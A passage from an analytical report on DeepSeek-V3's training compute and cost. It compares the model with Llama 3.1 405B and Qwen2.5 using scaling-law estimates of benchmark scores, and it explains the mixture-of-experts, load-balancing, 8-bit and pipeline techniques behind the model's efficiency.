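| GPUs in the cluster | 2,048 | over 16,000 | about 8 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $5.6 million | $62 million | 11 |

V3 used about an eleventh of Llama's compute, yet its base model scored higher on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report. The ratio depends slightly on the counting method. Zhao and colleagues put Llama at 2,448 billion FLOP per token, 9.8 times their figure for V3.

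DeepSeek's hours and FLOP were lower than Meta's by the same factor because each company's chips did about the same amount of arithmetic per second, roughly 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip for Meta and 3.4 × 10^14 for DeepSeek. The 8-bit format should have given DeepSeek an advantage, but its chips also spent time moving data between experts, which Meta's design did not require. DeepSeek's saving therefore came almost entirely from doing less arithmetic for each token.

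The gap between DeepSeek-V3's reported training compute and Llama's is too large for an ordinary reporting error to explain. To match Llama's compute with 37 billion active parameters, DeepSeek would have needed about 164 trillion tokens. Processing them in the reported GPU-hours would have required each chip to run at nearly twice its peak 8-bit speed, which is impossible. DeepSeek would therefore have had to understate both the tokens and the GPU-hours by a factor of eleven, and the training would have taken its cluster about 20 months.

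### What the $5.6 million leaves out

$5.6 million is a reasonable price for one training run. It assumes $2 per GPU-hour. Press assumed that a GPU costs $10,000 a year, mostly for the purchase of the chip, and that operating it could add 50–100%, which gives $1.70 to $2.30 an hour. The total is proportional to the hourly price, so V3 would have cost $2.8 million at $1 an hour and $11.2 million at $4.

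DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours may be slightly low. Its pre-training total is exactly its rounded figure of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens multiplied by the 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the company probably calculated the total from a typical speed, which would leave out time lost to breakdowns. In the Beam run, restarts cut utilisation from 21% to 18%. A similar loss would bring V3's pre-training to 3.1 million GPU-hours and add about $0.9 million to the cost.

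Research is a much larger omission, and DeepSeek disclosed it. In its report, DeepSeek calls $5.576 million "our total training costs", then says in the next sentence that this excludes earlier research and ablation experiments (training models with and without a feature to see whether it helps). The report describes several of these ablation experiments in enough detail to estimate their compute.

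| Feature tested | Active parameters | Tokens per run | Runs | Compute for all runs (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting two tokens at a time | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 2 | 0.4 × 10^23 |
| Predicting two tokens at a time | 20.9 billion | 540 billion | 2 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Spreading work evenly among experts | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 2 | 0.4 × 10^23 |
| Spreading work evenly among experts | 20.9 billion | 578 billion | 2 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
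| 8-bit arithmetic | about 2.4 billion | about 1 trillion | 2 | 0.3 × 10^23 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | about 21 billion | about 1 trillion | 2 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

The twelve runs total about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. At the same cost per operation, they would add about $1 million to V3's reported cost. This total may be slightly too high if DeepSeek used one run in two comparisons. It is far below DeepSeek's total research compute because it covers only the experiments the company chose to publish.

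Interconnects estimates that pre-training experiments used two to four times the compute reported for V3, which would add $11–22 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This is a guess based on the common practice of testing ideas in thousands of small runs before a large one. The author's team trained about 1,000 models while developing the post-training method for Tülu 3, and a table like DeepSeek's would have included only one of them.

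The reported 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training also cover only part of the work. At the pre-training speed, that is enough time to process about 28 billion tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 with two passes over 1.5 million examples, which would fit if the examples averaged fewer than about 9,000 tokens. But an internal version of R1 wrote much of the reasoning material, and DeepSeek trained specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming to produce the final examples. The 5,000 hours probably don't include training those specialist models, and they certainly don't include developing R1.

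Staff costs are additional. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors, and Interconnects estimates that a team of that size could easily cost more than $10 million a year. It estimates that DeepSeek's whole operation costs closer to $500 million a year, though its author did not know whether the company owned or rented its chips and was unsure of business costs in China.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

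The most widely quoted estimate of DeepSeek's hardware comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the slower H20. It estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created DeepSeek, had also bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021.

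These numbers are less certain than later press coverage suggests. Patel and colleagues presented the chip count as a belief, and the detailed model behind it is available only to paying clients. They broke down only part of the total, into about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and said that DeepSeek had orders for many more H20s, so it is unclear how many of the 50,000 were already running. High-Flyer and DeepSeek share the chips and use them for trading and serving customers as well as research.

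Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, went further and said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Stratechery suspected that he had misread an earlier post by Patel that mentioned more than 50,000 Hopper chips. Patel and colleagues warned against treating 50,000 Hopper chips as 50,000 H100s.

In June 2025, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s despite export controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In September 2025, DeepSeek's *Nature* paper on R1 put the cost of that model's additional training at $294,000. In material accompanying the paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that it owned A100s and had used them for preparatory experiments. This confirmed that the company did some of its research on hardware outside the V3 cluster, but not whether it had H100s.

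The dispute matters for judging export controls and DeepSeek's total spending, but it has little bearing on V3's training compute. Training the same model on the same tokens takes the same number of operations on any chip. Even the GPU-hours would be similar on H100s, which calculate at the same speed as H800s. With 10,000 H800s, DeepSeek could complete all 2.788 million GPU-hours in 12 days, so a large fleet would make it easier to do more training than it reported, but having the chips doesn't show that it did.

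The $1.6 billion is the price of a fleet that serves many projects for years, so it doesn't contradict the $5.6 million, which is the price of using 2,048 chips for about two months. The SemiAnalysis figures for servers and operation add up to about $1.45 per GPU-hour, if they cover four years and 50,000 chips are in constant use. Idle time would raise that towards the $2 that DeepSeek assumed.

### How the figure was read in January 2025

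DeepSeek published V3's cost in December 2024, but the figure became famous only after the company released R1 the following month, and news coverage then attributed it to R1. For example, Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* reported that DeepSeek said R1 had cost $6 million and taken 2,048 GPUs to train. Those figures are for V3 and exclude the reinforcement learning that turned V3's base model into R1.

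Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value in one day, according to TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim*. TechSpot attributed the fall to the claim that DeepSeek had trained R1 with a fraction of the resources that large technology companies use. Investors worried that developers would need fewer expensive chips.

That reading compared one company's final training run with other companies' entire budgets. Patel and colleagues likened this to treating the cost of one part as the cost of the whole product. They noted that the US company Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model, but had raised billions because it also had to pay for experiments, data and staff. How large DeepSeek's advantage appears depends heavily on which costs an analyst compares. The table uses rough estimates of yearly spending from Interconnects.

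| Comparison | DeepSeek | US company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run against final run, at $2 an hour | $5.6 million (V3) | $62 million (Llama 3.1 405B) | 11 |
| Yearly spending against yearly spending | about $500 million | about $10 billion | 20 |
| Final run against yearly spending | $5.6 million | about $10 billion | 1,800 |

Press coverage after the SemiAnalysis estimate often made the opposite mistake. Both Tom's Hardware and TechSpot compared the $1.6 billion of hardware with the training cost, as if the larger number disproved the smaller one. DeepSeek's hardware spending shows that a company needs far more than $6 million to produce a model like V3, but it doesn't change the elevenfold difference in training compute between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

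## What would compute-based estimates have predicted for DeepSeek-V3?

A trend line fitted to Meta's Llama 3.1 models predicts an MMLU score of about 75% for a model with DeepSeek-V3's training compute. V3's base model scored 87.1%, which would take 19 times as much compute as DeepSeek used, according to that line. A line fitted to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, released the same year, predicts about 83%, and matching V3's score would take only 2.3 times as much compute. The size of the error therefore depends mostly on which reference models are used.

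### The estimate from Llama 3.1

Base models make the cleanest comparison, because developers put very different amounts of work into post-training. Meta trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 by the same procedure, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives base-model scores for all of them. By the 6ND rule, the 8-billion-parameter model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, the 70-billion model 6.3 × 10^24, and the 405-billion model 3.8 × 10^25. The first two figures assume 15 trillion training tokens, the approximate size of Meta's dataset, and the third uses the 15.6 trillion that Meta reports for its largest model. V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the smallest Llama model and less than the middle one, so its score can be estimated by interpolation.

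Converting a score p to its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), turns the S-shaped curve of scores against compute into a roughly straight line. The least-squares fit to Meta's three MMLU scores is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.12 + 0.616 × log10(C / (3.3 × 10^24))

At V3's compute the last term is zero, so the predicted log-odds are 1.12, which correspond to a score of 75.4%. V3 actually scored 87.1%, which has log-odds of 1.91. For the predicted score to reach 87.1%, log10(C) must rise by (1.91 − 1.12)/0.616 = 1.28, which means 10^1.28, or 19, times V3's compute.

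The table shows the same calculation for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. V3's scores come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The estimates and multipliers are new calculations from published scores, not figures released by Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

| Benchmark | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B | Estimate for V3 | V3's score | Error (points) | Compute multiplier |
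|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.7 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 75.4 | 87.1 | 11.7 too low | 19 |
| MATH | 20.3 | 41.4 | 53.8 | 32.6 | 61.6 | 29.0 too low | 22 |
| MBPP | 47.6 | 66.2 | 73.4 | 59.4 | 75.4 | 16.0 too low | 14 |

The errors in percentage points don't depend much on the method of estimation. A straight line through the 8B and 70B models, ignoring the largest, gives a predicted MMLU score of 75.9% instead of 75.4%. Rescaling the scores so that guessing counts as zero gives 75.2%.

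The small Llama models also had far more training text than a balanced model would, which might have pulled the line down. An analyst can correct for this by replacing each model's compute, including V3's, with the compute a balanced model would need to reach the same loss, using the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted. This correction raises the estimate only to 76.0%.

The multipliers are less precise. V3 outscored even the 405B model on all three benchmarks, so the line has to be extended past its last point to estimate the compute that matches V3's scores. The 405B model used 11.5 times V3's compute, so if more compute would not have lowered Llama's scores, V3's multiplier against this family is more than 11 on these three tests. This lower bound does not depend on a fitted curve.

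### The estimate from Qwen2.5

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family provides more data points. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives base-model scores for seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and a training set of 18 trillion tokens. If every size was trained on all 18 trillion, their training compute ranges from 5.4 × 10^22 to 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. On that assumption, Qwen2.5-72B used 2.4 times as much compute as V3, and Qwen2.5-32B used 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, within about 5% of V3's total. An analyst could use Qwen2.5-32B's scores, with little adjustment, as the compute-based estimate for V3.

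| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-32B | Estimate for V3 from all seven sizes | V3's score | Error (points) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3 | 82.9 | 87.1 | 4.2 too low | 2.3 |
| MATH | 57.7 | 59.2 | 61.6 | 2.4 too low | 1.3 |
| MBPP | 84.5 | 82.2 | 75.4 | 6.8 too high | 0.4 |

On these figures, V3 did somewhat better than its training compute would predict in general knowledge, almost exactly as predicted in mathematics, and worse than predicted in programming. The programming result is mostly due to how the companies ran their tests, but that doesn't explain the contrast with Llama.

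Even before V3, Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.8% on MATH while Llama 3.1 8B, trained with nearly the same compute, scored 20.3%. The Llama line would have predicted about 22% for Qwen2.5-7B and given it a multiplier of 28, higher than V3's 22 on the same benchmark. An analyst who relied on the Llama line in late 2024 would have badly mispredicted MATH scores even if DeepSeek had released nothing.

Training data is a likely reason. Alibaba added the mathematics and programming text it had collected for its specialist models, along with synthetic text written by earlier Qwen models. Meta measured how much a little well-chosen text can do for a small model. When its engineers used the training questions from GSM8K and MATH at the end of the 8B model's training, its scores on held-out questions improved by 24.0% and 6.4%. The same treatment made almost no difference to the 405B model. (The engineers left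 such training sets out of the data for the released models.)

### Testing all the models the same way

Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek each ran their own tests, and a base model's score can change a lot depending on the examples in the prompt and how the tester extracts an answer. DeepSeek retested the largest Llama and Qwen models in the framework it used for V3, so those scores can be compared directly with V3's. In the table, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options, and HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python functions.

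| Benchmark | V3 | Llama 405B, tested by DeepSeek | Llama 405B, tested by Meta | Qwen2.5-72B, tested by DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-72B, tested by Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.1 | 84.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 86.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4 | 52.8 | 61.6 | 58.3 | 58.1 |
| MATH | 61.6 | 49.0 | 53.8 | 54.4 | 62.1 |
| GSM8K | 89.3 | 83.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 91.5 |
| HumanEval | 65.2 | 54.9 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
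| MBPP | 75.4 | 68.4 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 84.7 |

DeepSeek's scores for its rivals are lower than the rivals' own in eleven of the twelve comparisons, by as much as 12.1 points for Qwen on MBPP. This could be because DeepSeek's framework is stricter for every model, including V3, or because DeepSeek's engineers tuned it to suit their own model, and the table doesn't show which. V3 still beats Llama on all six tests when Meta's higher published scores are used, though by only 0.3 points on GSM8K. Against Alibaba's own scores for Qwen, V3 loses on MATH, GSM8K and MBPP.

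Assuming that DeepSeek's framework lowers the log-odds of every model in a family by the same amount as for the largest one, we can put the reference lines on DeepSeek's scale by moving each line down by that amount.

| Benchmark | Estimate from the adjusted Llama line | Multiplier | Estimate from the adjusted Qwen line | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.3 | 24 | 81.6 | 2.9 |
| MATH | 28.6 | 36 | 51.4 | 3.2 |
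| MBPP | 53.5 | 32 | 68.9 | 2.1 |

The adjustment removes the odd result on MBPP and makes the three benchmarks agree much better. V3's multiplier is 2 to about 3 against Qwen2.5 and 24 to 36 against Llama 3.1. The choice of reference family changes the multiplier about tenfold, far more than the choice of benchmark does.

V3 looks slightly better on the three benchmarks than across DeepSeek's whole comparison, which covers 31 scored benchmarks and treats gaps of up to 0.3 points as ties. V3 beat Llama 405B on 20, tied on six and lost on five. The losses were on two reading-comprehension tests drawn from English exams, a Chinese reading-comprehension test, a test of physical common sense and a set of factual questions. Against Qwen2.5-72B, V3 won 28, tied one and lost two. On the five tests that Llama won, V3's multiplier is below 11.5, if compute predicts the scores at all. Compute may not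 predict scores on the English exam questions, since Meta's 405B model scored slightly lower on them than its 70B model.

### Published predictions

Before training Llama 405B, Meta forecast its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. It fitted the two-stage method described earlier to small models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP. The extrapolation covered almost four orders of magnitude in compute, and Meta reports that it only slightly underestimated the final score.

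This is good evidence that compute-based estimates work for a developer who keeps the data and methods fixed. But it comes from only one, easy benchmark. Llama 70B already scored 92.9% on it and the 405B model 96.1%, so a forecast had little room to be wrong. Meta's formula also could not have been expected to work for DeepSeek, which used different data and a different architecture.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, addressed the problem of different families directly. They collected scores on standard benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families and looked for a few underlying quantities that would reproduce the whole table. A single one, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the main quantity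 rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. In their notation,

S = θ × log(C) + ν

where S is a model's capability, C is its training compute, and θ and ν are constants that differ between families. Families therefore differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. The same equation lets an analyst work out how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match any other model, and so calculate a compute multiplier with Llama 2 as the reference.

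Ruan and colleagues registered predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well, but they were based on the new models' scores on simple benchmarks rather than their training compute. The errors were much larger when the team used training compute across model families to predict stronger models' performance from weaker ones. V3 appeared three months after the check. On this account, predicting its scores from compute would also have required knowing DeepSeek's efficiency, which requires at least one tested model from the same family.

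The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives scores for a test model with 20.9 billion active parameters that used about 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP, 2% of V3's compute. It scored 66.6% on MMLU, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B, which used more than ten times as much compute. DeepSeek, at least, could therefore see its advantage over Llama long before the full run.

Extrapolating from this test model to V3's compute predicts 85% on MMLU with the Llama line's slope and 90% with Qwen's. V3 scored 87.1%. The predictions for the other two benchmarks are too high: 73–75% on MATH, where V3 scored 61.6%, and 83–90% on MBPP, where it scored 75.4%. One reason may be that the test model had 26 training tokens per active parameter and V3 had 400, so each additional operation probably improved V3 less. Starting from a model in the same family removes the large underestimate, but a 49-fold extrapolation from one model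 is still unreliable.

Across model families, training compute also predicts the scores of base models less reliably than the best scores of post-trained models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that a base model often scores lower than one from another family with less compute, while the best score reached after post-training rises steadily with compute. A line through the best post-trained models would show what score is attainable at a given compute budget, but not how much of a particular model's score came from pre-training, the stage covered by V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

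*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with a single model, Llama 405B, which used eleven times as many GPU-hours. It concludes from this gap that better training methods could keep raising capabilities even if compute stopped growing. The gap supports that conclusion, but the paper fits no curve that would give an expected score for V3, so it cannot show how wrong a compute-based estimate would have been.

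### How much of the error survives the objections

Some questions in popular benchmarks are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys, so Krajewski and colleagues propose a version of their law in which even a perfect model scores below 100%. If the highest attainable MMLU score were 93%, for example, the Llama line's estimate for V3 would rise slightly to 76.0%, but the multiplier would rise from 19 to 25, making V3's result more surprising. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale of capability and difficulty, without assuming anything about compute.

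Chance matters more on MBPP, which has only about 500 problems. Under Meta's margin-of-error formula, V3's score is uncertain by about 3.8 points either way. That alone means V3's multiplier on the unadjusted Llama line could be anywhere from 7 to 29. HumanEval has even fewer problems, and Meta gives its 405B model a margin of 7.5 points on it.

**Few reference models.** The Llama line has two constants fitted to only three models, so there is almost no way to test whether the trend is straight. This hardly affects the estimate for V3, whose compute lies within the range of those models, but multipliers of 24 or 36 suggest little more than that the true value is well above 11. The Qwen line is fitted to seven models and comes within 2 points of each one's MMLU score.

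**Dense formulas and mixture-of-experts models.** Llama 3.1 and the seven Qwen models are dense, so they use all their parameters for every token. The 6ND count for V3 doesn't show what its 634 billion inactive parameters contribute. In DeepSeek's comparison, V3's measured loss on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, was 1.1% higher than Llama 405B's. The loss formula with the refitted constants predicts that V3's loss would be 3.1% higher than Llama's if N is the 37 billion active parameters, and 0.3% lower if N is all 671 billion. The measured value falls between the two. This is only a rough check, because it applies the formula far beyond the range of the data used to fit it, and to a different text.

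Part of the reason a dense formula underestimates V3 seems to be that it ignores the inactive parameters. Alibaba's engineers account for these by adjusting both active and total parameters when they design a mixture-of-experts model to match a dense one. The compute-based estimate was still too low, because V3 needed less compute than the formula assumes for its capability. But some of the extra capability comes from the mixture-of-experts design, which was already known, rather than from anything particular to DeepSeek.

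V3's advantage over Llama is also smaller when measured by loss. V3's loss was slightly higher than Llama 405B's, so its multiplier on this measure is below 11.5. Qwen2.5-72B had a much higher loss than either, at 0.638 bits per byte of text against 0.548 for V3, despite its strong test scores. Qwen would have seemed the inefficient family to an analyst who compared the models on this text instead of on exam questions.

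In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured how much scores usually deviate from a compute trend, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the log-odds of each MMLU-Pro score to the logarithm of training compute, with separate adjustments for release period and developer. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all models and 45% among major developers.

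Even after both adjustments, major developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. If that spread is symmetric, compute-based estimates are off by a factor of more than 6.4, in either direction, for about one model in five. V3's multiplier of 2 to 3 against Qwen2.5 is well below 6.4 and so an ordinary error, but its multiplier of more than 11 against Llama is above it.

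The slope that Mertens and colleagues found gives a similar split when applied to V3's own MMLU-Pro score. With DeepSeek's test results, V3's multiplier is 47 relative to Llama 405B and 5 relative to Qwen2.5-72B. With Meta's published Llama score, the multiplier relative to that model drops to 16.

Mertens and colleagues also estimate that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, compared with 60 times for Microsoft. These figures are averages over all of a company's models, including small ones, so they don't measure V3's own efficiency. But they make it unlikely that DeepSeek's models as a group were exceptional for their compute.

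## Why did DeepSeek-V3 need so little compute?

DeepSeek-V3 needed little training compute mainly because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Scaling experiments suggest that a mixture-of-experts model like V3 can match a dense model's loss using between a fifth and a twelfth of the compute. That saving could account for most or all of the elevenfold compute gap between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Better training data probably explains much of V3's lead over Llama on mathematics and programming tests, but DeepSeek has published little about that data.

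Several of V3's best-known innovations saved GPU-hours or memory without changing the number of operations, so they barely affect an estimate based on training compute.

| Design choice | What it improves | Effect on capability per FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | operations per token | large gain |
| New load-balancing method | use of the experts | small gain |
| Multi-token prediction | learning from each token | small gain |
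| Training data | not measured | probably a large gain on some tests |
| 8-bit arithmetic | GPU-hours and memory | none, or a slight loss |
| DualPipe and communication software | GPU-hours | none |
| Multi-head latent attention | memory when the model runs | close to none |

### How the mixture-of-experts layers work

In each layer of a language model, a feed-forward network follows attention and processes each token separately. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced this network with 257 small ones, called experts. Every token uses the single shared expert and eight of the 256 routed experts.

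V3 selects the eight experts by comparing the token's internal representation, a list of 7,168 numbers, with a learned list of the same length for each routed expert. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token. V3 then averages their outputs, weighted by score, and adds the output of the shared expert.

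If every token used all 671 billion parameters instead of 37 billion, training would take 18 times as many operations. Different tokens use different experts, so V3 can store much more information than a dense model with 37 billion parameters.

DeepSeek also made the experts unusually small. Their inner layers are 2,048 numbers wide, compared with 28,672 for a conventional expert in a model of V3's width. Small experts allow more combinations. There are about 4 × 10^14 ways to choose eight experts out of 256. Merging them into 32 experts, each eight times as large, and sending each token to one would take about the same computation but allow only 32 choices. The shared expert can learn what is useful for nearly all tokens, which leaves the routed experts freer to specialise.

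### How much of the gap sparsity explains

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured the benefit of this kind of sparsity directly. Their team at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. For each mixture-of-experts design, they calculated a compute multiplier, with a dense model of equal loss as the reference. Their fitted law is approximately

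multiplier = (A + 0.0163)^(1.23 − 0.0761 log10 C − 0.117 log2 G + 0.0167 (log2 G)²)

A is the share of experts that process each token, C is the training compute, and G is the granularity, which is twice the model's width divided by an expert's inner width. The paper doesn't state the bases of the logarithms, but the ones used here reproduce its predictions. For V3, A is 9/257, or 3.5%, and G is 7. The last column divides the 11.5-fold difference in compute between Llama 3.1 405B and V3 by the predicted multiplier.

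| Training compute in the formula (FLOP) | Predicted multiplier for V3's design | What remains of 11.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 (bottom of the main experiments) | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 × 10^20 (top of the main experiments) | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 × 10^22 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 3.3 × 10^24 (V3's own compute) | 12 | 1.0 |

If the last row is right, sparsity explains the whole gap. But the 12 is much less certain than the 4.8, because V3 used 11,000 times as much compute as the largest of the main experiments. Tian and colleagues did check one prediction at a larger scale, by training a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model reached a slightly lower loss and scored slightly higher on benchmarks with a seventh of the compute. Its training run still used only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a 640th of V3's total.

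Older results are broadly consistent with this range. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites Google's Switch Transformer, which trained about seven times as fast as a dense model with the same operations per token. It also cites DeepSeek's earlier 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which matched Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a multiplier of 2.5. That model was much less sparse than V3, with about 17% of its parameters active compared with V3's 5.5%. The paper's overall estimate for mixture-of-experts is 7 to 11, but the 11 is the ratio of Llama 405B's GPU-hours to V3's. Using that ratio assumes that mixture-of-experts accounts for the whole gap, so it can't help explain the gap.

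The law predicts loss, so V3's loss is the fairest test of it. V3's loss on the Pile was 1.1% higher than Llama 405B's. This implies a multiplier of about 9 for V3 under the power law from Kaplan and colleagues, and about 3 under the refitted Chinchilla formula. Neither is precise at this scale, but sparsity could plausibly account for all of V3's advantage in loss.

Sparsity can't account for all of V3's advantage on benchmarks. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's multiplier against the Llama line was 24 to 36 on MMLU, MATH and MBPP, which leaves a factor of 2 to 8 for other causes. Against Alibaba's Qwen2.5 line, the multiplier was only 2 to 3. The Qwen2.5 models are dense, so sparsity alone should have given V3 a larger lead. Alibaba's data and methods therefore seem to have suited these tests better than DeepSeek's.

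### Load balancing and multi-token prediction

Mixture-of-experts models can fail if a few experts receive most of the tokens. Those experts learn faster and so receive still more tokens, while the others stay almost untrained and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use, called an auxiliary loss, to the quantity that training minimizes, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text.

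DeepSeek gave each routed expert an adjustable bias, which V3 adds to the expert's score when selecting the top eight. After each training step, the training program lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded expert by the same amount. V3 still uses the original scores to weight the experts' outputs, so the bias affects only which experts process a token. DeepSeek calls the method "auxiliary-loss-free", though V3 kept a very weak penalty against extreme imbalance within a single passage.

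Multi-token prediction trains V3 to predict the next two tokens at each position in the text, instead of only the next one. After "the cat", an ordinary model learns to predict "sat". V3 has an extra module that takes the main model's internal representation at that point, combines it with the correct next token, "sat", and predicts the token after it, "on". Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus a fraction of the extra module's loss, 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the rest. DeepSeek suggests that this gives the model more to learn from each token and may encourage it to plan ahead.

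Judging by V3's published dimensions, the extra module added about 4% to the training compute. The 6ND count leaves this out. After training, users can discard the module or use it to speed up the model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that its predictions are correct 80–90% of the time, which lets V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives results for both methods at two model sizes. Each cell shows the score without the method, then with it.

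| Measure | Balancing, 2.4 billion active | Balancing, 20.9 billion active | Multi-token, 2.4 billion active | Multi-token, 20.9 billion active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile loss (lower is better) | 0.727 → 0.724 | 0.656 → 0.652 | 0.729 → 0.729 | 0.658 → 0.657 |
| MMLU | 51.0 → 51.8 | 68.3 → 67.2 | 50.0 → 53.3 | 67.5 → 66.6 |
| GSM8K | 27.1 → 29.6 | 70.7 → 74.5 | 25.4 → 31.4 | 72.3 → 74.0 |
| MATH | 10.9 → 11.1 | 37.2 → 39.6 | 10.7 → 12.6 | 38.6 → 39.8 |
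| HumanEval | 22.0 → 22.6 | 40.2 → 46.3 | 20.7 → 26.8 | 44.5 → 53.7 |
| MBPP | 36.6 → 35.8 | 59.2 → 61.2 | 35.8 → 36.8 | 61.6 → 62.2 |

The gains are fairly consistent but small. Multi-token prediction raised the scores on eight of DeepSeek's nine benchmarks at each size, though it barely changed the loss. Judging by the slope of the Llama line, the balancing method improved the larger model's MATH score about as much as 30% more compute would, and multi-token prediction about as much as 14% more. Both methods lowered the larger model's MMLU score by about a point. Each comparison uses a single pair of runs, so even the 9-point gain on HumanEval could be partly luck.

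The balancing method seems to help because it lets an individual passage use the experts unevenly, so that some can specialise in a subject such as programming. The bias itself may not be the source of the benefit. DeepSeek also tried a conventional penalty that required balance only across a whole batch of text. On a model with 1 billion parameters, this penalty and the bias method both gave a loss of 2.253, compared with 2.258 for a penalty that required balance within each passage. A test with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

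### Savings in GPU-hours and memory

The 8-bit numbers that sped up V3's training are much less precise than 16-bit ones. If one value in a large table is unusually big, scaling the whole table to fit the 8-bit range can round the small values to zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled the values passing through the model in groups of 128, and the parameters in blocks of 128 by 128. The chip also loses precision when it adds up many products. In one test with 4,096 products per sum, the error reached almost 2%. DeepSeek's software avoided this by moving the running total to a 32-bit format after every 128 products. It also kept attention, expert selection and other sensitive steps in higher precision.

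In DeepSeek's 8-bit ablations, both test models' losses stayed within 0.25% of those of their 16-bit versions. But training of the smaller model broke down when the engineers used 128-by-128 blocks for one type of value in the backward pass. By Kaplan's power law, a 0.25% higher loss corresponds to using about 5% less compute. So 8-bit arithmetic may have slightly lowered V3's capability per FLOP, though it made each FLOP cheaper.

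DualPipe reduces the time GPUs sit idle. DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 groups on different GPUs, and batches of text passed from group to group as on an assembly line. GPUs in such a line wait while the first batches arrive and the last ones finish. V3's GPUs also had to exchange data between experts, which took about as long as the calculations. DualPipe feeds batches in from both ends of the line, and each GPU exchanges data for one batch while it calculates for another.

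According to the formulas in DeepSeek's report, a common schedule with 16 groups leaves each chip idle for the time of 45 forward passes, while DualPipe leaves it idle for 14. These figures assume that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, and they ignore communication. An earlier method called ZB1P already reduces the idle time to 15 forward passes, so DualPipe's main advantage here is that it overlaps communication with computation. Without that overlap, pre-training might have taken up to twice as long, or about 5.3 million GPU-hours, for the same 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

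Links within a machine were about three times as fast as links between machines, so DeepSeek reduced the traffic between machines by limiting each token to experts on at most four of them. The communication software sent the token once to each of those machines, and the faster internal links passed it on to the GPUs that held the experts. Communication still occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU.

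Multi-head latent attention saves memory when people use the model, which makes long conversations much cheaper to serve, but it contributes little to the gap in training compute. To generate text, a model stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, the keys and the values, to avoid recomputing them. With V3's dimensions, standard attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 compresses them into 512, adds 64 that record the token's position, and reconstructs the keys and values when it needs them. That comes to 70 kilobytes per token across all layers, compared with 516 for Llama 405B. DeepSeek reports quality comparable to that of standard attention.

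### What remains for data

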